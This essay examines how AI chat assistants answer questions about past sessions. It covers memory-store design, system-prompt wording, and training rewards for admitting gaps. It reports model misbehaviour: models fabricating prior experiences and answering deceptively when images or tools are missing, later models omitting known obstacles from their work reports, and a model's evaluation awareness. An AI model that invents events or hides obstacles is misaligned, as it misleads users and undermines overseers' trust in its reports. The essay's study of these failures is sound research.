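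The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 handled this better. Willison reports that it allowed Claude to say "I don't have access to X" only after checking that no suitable tool existed. The 9 November version keeps the idea. It appears in English in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's page. When a user refers to past context that isn't in memory, Claude should look for a tool before asking the user or saying the information is unavailable. If Claude has a tool for searching chats but the search returns nothing relevant, the prompt tells it to "respond normally" but doesn't specify whether to mention the gap.

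Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a newer model, is also dated 9 November. It lists chat search and memory among the settings a user can turn on, but it has no instructions for answering a question about an earlier chat. It does cover missing files: "A prompt implying a file is present doesn't mean one is". A similar line about earlier sessions would be easy to add.

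Anthropic may have added a rule about searching past chats to text it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published text also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, where such a rule would naturally go.

There is some evidence that such rules exist. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to its reply, further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and include notes on the memory system and the past-chat tools. Those blocks are in Claude's context while it answers, so its account is more credible than a description of a lost session would be. But it is still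 a model's report about itself, and Anthropic hasn't published the blocks, so the account can't be compared with them.

### Searching past chats or inserting saved details

A model can report a gap in its memory accurately only if something in its context window reveals the gap, so the design of the memory store affects what any instruction can achieve. In 2025 Claude searched past chats, while ChatGPT inserted details from them automatically. Claude had one tool that searched by topic and another that listed recent chats, optionally between two dates. According to Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to*, it used them only when the user asked. Willison preferred Claude's approach because users could see when the model had searched.

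A search tool also helps, because its results enter the context window. If a search for "thesis" finds nothing, the model can accurately report that it looked and found no match. Listing the chats from last Tuesday works even better for the student's question, because it doesn't depend on guessing the right keyword. If that list is empty, the model can say that none of the saved chats it can search are from Tuesday.

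With automatic insertion, the model usually receives only the details the product selected. Notes about the student's thesis could come from three sessions or thirty. If none of them mentions Tuesday's session, it may not have happened, or the product may have selected other details. Leaving out the assistant's replies, as ChatGPT did in 2025, creates another gap. If the assistant suggested dropping the survey and the student replied "Yes, let's do that", the text given to the later model would show that she agreed to something, but not what it was.

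How much an empty result means depends on how likely the product was to find a real session. Let p be the chance that the session took place, judged before looking, and s the chance that the model would find it if it did. Then

P(session took place | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Users are usually right about having had a conversation, so suppose that p is 90%. The values of s below are invented for illustration.

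| What the model has | Chance of finding a real session (s) | Chance that the session took place, if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Details inserted from a few sessions | 20% | 88% |
| A keyword search | 80% | 64% |
| A nearly complete list of that day's chats | 99% | 8% |

The student is still probably right after a failed keyword search, so "We never discussed your thesis" would be a bad inference. Only the nearly complete list makes a denial reasonable, and even one incognito chat makes a store incomplete.

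The drawback of searching is that the model has to decide to do it. If it doesn't recognise that "the plan" refers to an earlier chat, it won't look. Inserted details don't depend on that decision, so they help with references the model would otherwise miss. Claude now combines the two methods. According to Anthropic, it saves notes by topic as the user chats and can also search the original conversations, linking to the chats it used.

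Combining notes and chats helps most when both cover the same sessions, but sometimes they don't. Since August 2026, deleting a chat no longer deletes the notes Claude made from it, so a note may survive with no conversation to check it against. Under the older system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, Claude updates its summary only once a day, so an afternoon question about that morning's chat may come before the summary includes it.

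Developers who insert details automatically could remove much of the ambiguity by stating what the details cover, for example "Notes from 12 of 40 sessions, none from 3 March". This would show the model how incomplete its notes are.

### Errors that arise when a product saves a memory

A complete memory store doesn't help if its contents are wrong. Some memory systems have a language model rewrite what people said as short facts instead of keeping the original words. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two of these systems, mem0 and LangMem, by telling them in passing that someone called Alice was now an administrator. Both always turned the remark into a confident statement about her access rights, while a third store that kept each message word for word never did.

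Kwon then asked five models to decide on requests from Alice, who was only allowed to view files. When the saved note said "Alice's clearance is admin", all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made little difference except with Claude Haiku 4.5, which dropped to 47%. When the note said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted nothing, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. A memory store that drops "probably" therefore removes a word that would have made these models more cautious.

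A model can also grant requests wrongly when the saved fact was once true. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost her rights. When the same session mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated the record, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a session the store never received, the saved fact gave no sign of its age, and the model wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

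The student's survey could go wrong in the same way. If she says on Monday that she might drop it, the memory store may record that she is dropping it. If she later asks what she decided, the model would repeat the note accurately and so describe a decision she never made.

Kwon found that warning a model about possible errors in its memory worked poorly. Labelling the notes from mem0 "unverified" reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the models outright not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants in the access task, but the models then passed every decision to a human, even when the memory was correct. The equivalent in a chat assistant would be saying "I can't be sure" about every past session, including those it has on record.

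Three of the models made the right decision every time when they could also consult a second source, a staff directory. Kwon points out that the directory was always correct in this test, which real second sources may not be. The scenarios were also few and artificial, and deciding on access isn't the same as recalling a conversation. Still, the result supports keeping the original wording of a chat where the model can check it, so that a note is not the only evidence.

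Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, traced each wrong answer about the long conversations in LoCoMo, the collection behind OP-Bench, to the first stage that failed: saving the memory, retrieving it or combining it with others. When a model answered although the conversation lacked the necessary evidence, saving failed first in 97.7% of cases, leaving unsupported or overgeneralised content in the store. When the answer was in the conversation but the model got it wrong, retrieval failed first in 63.8% of cases.

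The 97.7% figure probably understates the model's responsibility. The method assigns each error to the earliest failure, so an error counts against saving even if the model could have noticed that the notes didn't answer the question. But Ha and colleagues also found that 66.6% of these unsupported answers involved a collision between kinds of memory, such as a single event and a general fact, which made an unanswerable question look answerable. That would help explain why memory stores made models worse at resisting false memories in OP-Bench.

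Their own system stores events, lasting facts and rules of behaviour separately and dates each entry. A new entry can update only entries of its own kind, so a remark about one afternoon can't overwrite a lasting fact. To answer a question, the system estimates which kinds of memory the question needs and searches mainly those. On HaluMem, a test of hallucination in memory systems, this design scored 89.5% for avoiding hallucinations, which the researchers report as an improvement of up to 28%. For a question about last Tuesday, the separation should at least make it easier to see that the system has facts about the thesis but no event on that day.

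### Denying a record that is there

A model can deny knowing something that is in its context window. In August 2026, a developer who runs a chatbot with its own memory store, and logs everything the model reads, documented an example. The developer mentioned having completed a course on AI safety and added, "I don't know if you knew that". The model replied that it hadn't known, because it had no memory of earlier conversations. But the developer had mentioned the course six days earlier, and that message was in the context window, labelled as part of a past conversation. About twenty hours later, the same system brought up its saved memories without being asked and said that the two of them had discussed the matter before.

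The developer then searched 88 calls in which the model had received saved memories and found two apparent denials, one of which turned out to be a false alarm. One in 88 should not be read as an estimate of how common false denials are, because it comes from a single system and the search may have missed denials worded differently.

The developer's possible explanations are more useful than the count because they call for different remedies. The model may have overlooked the memories because they came at the end of a long prompt, so moving them might help. It may not have treated the inserted text as its own memory, so a different label might help. Or it may have used a stock phrase prompted by the developer's wording. A rule against claiming to lack memory addresses only the last explanation, and it could make a model less likely to report a real gap.

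### Sample instructions for the four situations

The instructions below are untested, but they draw on the evidence above. When there is no memory store, a developer could write:

> You cannot see any earlier session with this user. If the user refers to one, say so first and ask them to paste in what they have. Do not guess what it contained.

The instruction begins with a fact about the model's situation, as Chen's apparently did. It avoids "don't remember", which would suggest a lapse, and the admission comes first so that the reply doesn't open with "We agreed to". If the product later gains a memory store, the developer has to delete the instruction, or it will cause false denials.

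For a store that holds the session:

> The section headed "Earlier sessions" is your record of past sessions with this user. When you use it, give the date and say who said what. Keep words such as "might" and "probably". Do not say that you have no memory of earlier sessions when the answer is in this section.

Calling the section "your record" is meant to make the model treat it as memory. Giving the date lets the student notice that a plan is old, and naming the speaker lets her object if the model credits her with its own suggestion. The ban on denials applies only when the answer is in the record, so it shouldn't stop the model from reporting a gap.

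For a store that lacks the session:

> If the record does not answer the question, search by date and then by topic. If you still find no answer, say what you searched, what related notes you have and what is missing. Do not infer a missing decision from related notes.

Like the Opus 4.7 prompt, this wording requires the model to search before denying anything, but it also covers what to do if the search fails. Asking for the related notes keeps the model from denying that it has any records when only Tuesday's is missing. The last sentence is there because true details about the thesis could make an invented decision sound convincing.

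For a session that never happened:

> Finding nothing does not prove that a session never took place. Do not confirm or deny that it did. Say that you cannot tell, and ask what the user recalls. Treat the reply as the user's account, and do not save it as a record of that session.

The model can't distinguish this situation from the previous one, so a developer has to include both instructions in the same prompt. "Do not confirm" keeps the model from accepting the false presupposition, and "or deny" keeps it from contradicting a student whose chat was incognito. The final sentence protects later sessions, because if the student misremembers and the product saves her version as fact, the next model to read the store will find a record of a conversation that never took place.

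## Which training makes models report memory gaps honestly?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes, in its discussion of sycophancy, that system prompts are easy to change but influence a model's output less than post-training, the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. A less sycophantic model should be slower to agree when a student says they discussed a thesis last Tuesday, though OpenAI didn't report testing that. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to admit when it lacks something it needs, which is closer to the student's case, where the model lacks the earlier conversation.

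### Training on impossible tasks

Like Transluce, OpenAI found that o3 would sometimes claim to have done things it hadn't or "fabricate prior experiences". To reduce this in GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others needed a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. In the rest, OpenAI had deleted something important from the request, such as an image the user asks about.

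To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted the responses it classed as deceptive. It ran similar tests with broken browsing tools and coding tasks. It also used AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
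| Browsing tools broken: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

The improvement on missing images is very large, but the test resembled the model's training, which included requests with missing content. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, the model improved by only nine percentage points and still failed to abstain almost half the time. This suggests that it learned to report particular kinds of missing input much better than it learned to recognise unanswerable questions in general.

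The improvement was also smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large sample of realistic conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a drop of a little over half, compared with nine tenths on the image test. On a test set, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. It covered many kinds of deception, most of them unrelated to missing input.

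### Later models did not improve steadily

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the image test on two newer models. This time it counted any attempt to answer as a failure, so the new figures may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%.

| Failure rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Images removed, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
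| Browsing tools broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Sample of real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.2 was much worse than GPT-5.1 at admitting that an image was missing. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with instructions like "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 obeyed instead of abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's failure rate was also 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's when the format was lenient. But the student could easily cause the same conflict by asking, "In one word, which method did we choose last Tuesday?", so a model has to learn that it may break the format to report a memory gap.

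Deception in real conversations fell sharply between the same two models, so a company that tracked only this overall rate would have missed the regression on missing images. It could also miss a regression on questions about earlier sessions, because few users ask them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models got a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. A model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new family. These ratios show a clear improvement but not how common the failure is.

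The cause of the improvement is also unclear. OpenAI changed many things for GPT-6 Astra, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort.

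The newest equivalent is probably the "Blocker Deception" evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the card, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A model could similarly recognise that it has no record of what happened on Tuesday and still not mention it, so training has to reward reporting the gap as well as recognising it.

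### Rewards for "I don't know"

When a task is impossible, the developer knows in advance that the model should say it can't do it. Ordinary questions are harder to train on, because the model can answer some of them and not others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for help with homework and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis.

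A developer can also give abstention a reward of its own. If "I don't know" earns a, answering pays when

p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | Answer when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 99% |

When the model can't see a session, the exact penalty for a wrong answer hardly matters. If the chance of guessing the student's decision is one in a thousand, even a penalty of one hundredth of a point means that guessing loses points on average. The penalty matters more when the memory store holds a related note. For example, a note that the student was leaning towards case studies might make that decision 70% likely. A model trained with λ = 1 should then answer "case studies", while one trained with λ = 100 should say that the record doesn't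 show what the student decided.

The formula assumes that the model can judge its own chances, which models often overestimate. In practice the model doesn't calculate a threshold during training but learns from comparisons between its own attempts. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and each attempt is judged against the others:

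advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows what a model learns from a group of two attempts when the grader rewards only right answers, and when it also scores wrong answers differently from abstentions.

| The two attempts | Two-way reward (right or not) | Three-way reward (1, 0, −1) |
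|---|---|---|
| Right answer and "I don't know" | Favours the right answer | Favours the right answer |
| Right answer and wrong answer | Favours the right answer | Favours the right answer |
| "I don't know" and wrong answer | No preference | Favours "I don't know" |

Under the two-way reward, abstaining never scores higher than answering and sometimes scores lower, so training can only make it rarer. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention quickly fell to almost zero with this reward, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level.

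But a fixed three-way reward can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and attributes it to the mix of attempts within each training group. Most groups that provided a training signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these always favours abstaining. Once a model abstains most of the time, few groups contain a right answer that could reinforce answering. *KARL* therefore ties the reward to what the model appears to know.

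*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Showing models examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could also help, if applied carefully. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only when the model writes it.

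OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how small the loss can be. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model, without web search | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

GPT-5 Thinking mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its accuracy was only two points lower. Nearly all its extra abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers, although OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to a particular reward.

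The results for the larger model, GPT-5 Thinking, are more relevant to questions about earlier sessions. Training a model to report one kind of gap evidently doesn't make it report every kind. GPT-5 Thinking usually noticed when an image was missing, but it abstained on only about one factual question in 20 and got 40% wrong.

### Confessions after the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to get an honest report from a model that has already given a bad answer. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it for a confession, an account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, a grader scored the confession only for honesty. That score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to guessing without lowering that reward.

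The method depends on it being easier to admit a fault than to invent a cover story that fools the grader. In tests meant to provoke hallucination and other misbehaviour, the model often confessed to problems it had concealed in its answer. Training made its confessions modestly more honest.

A confession could reveal a gap that the model hadn't noticed, if the evidence is still available when the model confesses. Suppose a model with no memory store tells the student, "We agreed to drop the survey." When asked afterwards what it based this on, the model can reread the context window and find nothing about Tuesday, even if it never considered the question while answering. Llama 3.1 did something similar when it checked an inserted opening against its intention only when asked to report.

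A confession can't help when the stored memory is wrong. If the memory store records that a student dropped her survey when she didn't, a model that repeats the note has nothing to confess because it didn't make anything up.

Even a good confession comes after the invented answer. The method rewards the answer and the confession separately, so it doesn't directly teach the model to answer better. A chat product would have to show the student the confession or use it to correct the answer before she saw it.

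### What the constitution and the Model Spec ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated. A calibrated model expresses exactly as much confidence as it has and acknowledges when it doesn't know something.

The constitution also notes that Claude often can't remember previous interactions, and encourages it to think afresh about what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming its case mirrors a human's. This is sensible advice if models invent sessions partly by imitating people who attended the meetings they describe. But a Claude model with a memory store can read about some sessions and not others, so "often can't remember" is no longer enough guidance.

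Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude helps produce training data from it, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. It isn't known how many of these conversations, if any, involve a user asking about an earlier session.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. The first version, from May 2024, was more specific and ranked the possible outcomes:

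confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

By this ranking, "I have no record of that" is better than "I think you decided on the case studies" if the second statement is wrong. The ranking also separates hedged mistakes from confident ones, which a three-way reward would score the same.

A speaker on OpenAI's podcast said the company writes the Spec mainly for people to understand and never changes the wording just to teach its models better. The speaker also said the Spec doesn't fully describe some product features, including memory. Its general honesty rules therefore have to cover questions about past sessions.

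The GPT-6 Astra card briefly describes how OpenAI uses the Spec in training. The model works through many varied examples of how the principles apply in real situations, and OpenAI hopes its judgement will carry over to new ones. Neither company's account shows how much its document changes what a model does when it lacks a record, because both companies combine the document with much other training.

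### Leading models still guess at very different rates

Both documents favour admitting uncertainty, but strong models differ enormously in how often they do it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer:

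hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The firm reported these rates in October and November 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

The effort settings make the comparison imperfect, but they probably can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. All four are recent models from leading companies, so general ability evidently doesn't determine whether a model guesses.

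A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an autumn version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* table, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort shows the opposite pattern. It had the highest accuracy in that table, at 67%, and an overall score of 43, one point behind the leader. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have been wrong on about 24% of the questions, or roughly 73% of the 33% it didn't get right. It answered enough questions correctly to score near the top despite guessing often.

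Knowing more about the world doesn't protect a model from making up an answer when a student asks about last Tuesday's session. If the model treated that question like one about an unfamiliar fact, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would predict its behaviour better than its overall score. But some of the wrong answers on that benchmark are probably sincere mistakes about half-remembered facts, and a model can't half-remember a session it never saw, so the hallucination rate may not carry over to questions about past sessions.

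### Training on earlier sessions

None of the training described here is reported to have used questions about earlier sessions. OpenAI's impossible tasks involved missing tools, files and images, and the reward studies used questions with checkable answers. OP-Bench and LongMemEval come closer, but both are tests, not training methods.

The results would carry over only if a model recognised a missing session as missing input, which is harder than noticing a missing image because nothing in a new session looks incomplete. The model would also need training that continues past one reply, so that it learns to keep reporting the gap when the user demands a one-word answer or asks again, unlike the WildChat model that gave in over the log file.

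Developers could use saved chats to train this honesty more directly, though the approach is untested. They could ask the same question with the session in the context window, with only related notes, and with neither. Grading would be fairly easy because the developer would know exactly what the model could read.

| What the model can read | Best reward | Lower reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
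| The session | The recorded decision | The decision with needless hedging | A different decision, or a false denial |
| Related notes only | What the notes cover and what is missing | "I don't know" | An invented decision |
| Nothing | "I can't see earlier sessions" | Asking for details without admitting the gap | An invented decision |

The first row is meant to prevent false denials. If almost every training question concerned a missing session, the model could score well by always claiming to have no memory, much as *KARL*'s models could drift towards abstaining. A plain three-way reward can't teach the best answer in the second row, "I have notes about your thesis, but nothing from Tuesday", because it gives the same score to "I don't know", which is far less useful to the student.

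Developers would then need to test the model on products and phrasings that weren't in its training. GPT-5 did best on the gaps that most resembled its training, so a model trained on "What did we decide last Tuesday?" might still invent an answer when a user writes, "Carry on from where my laptop died."
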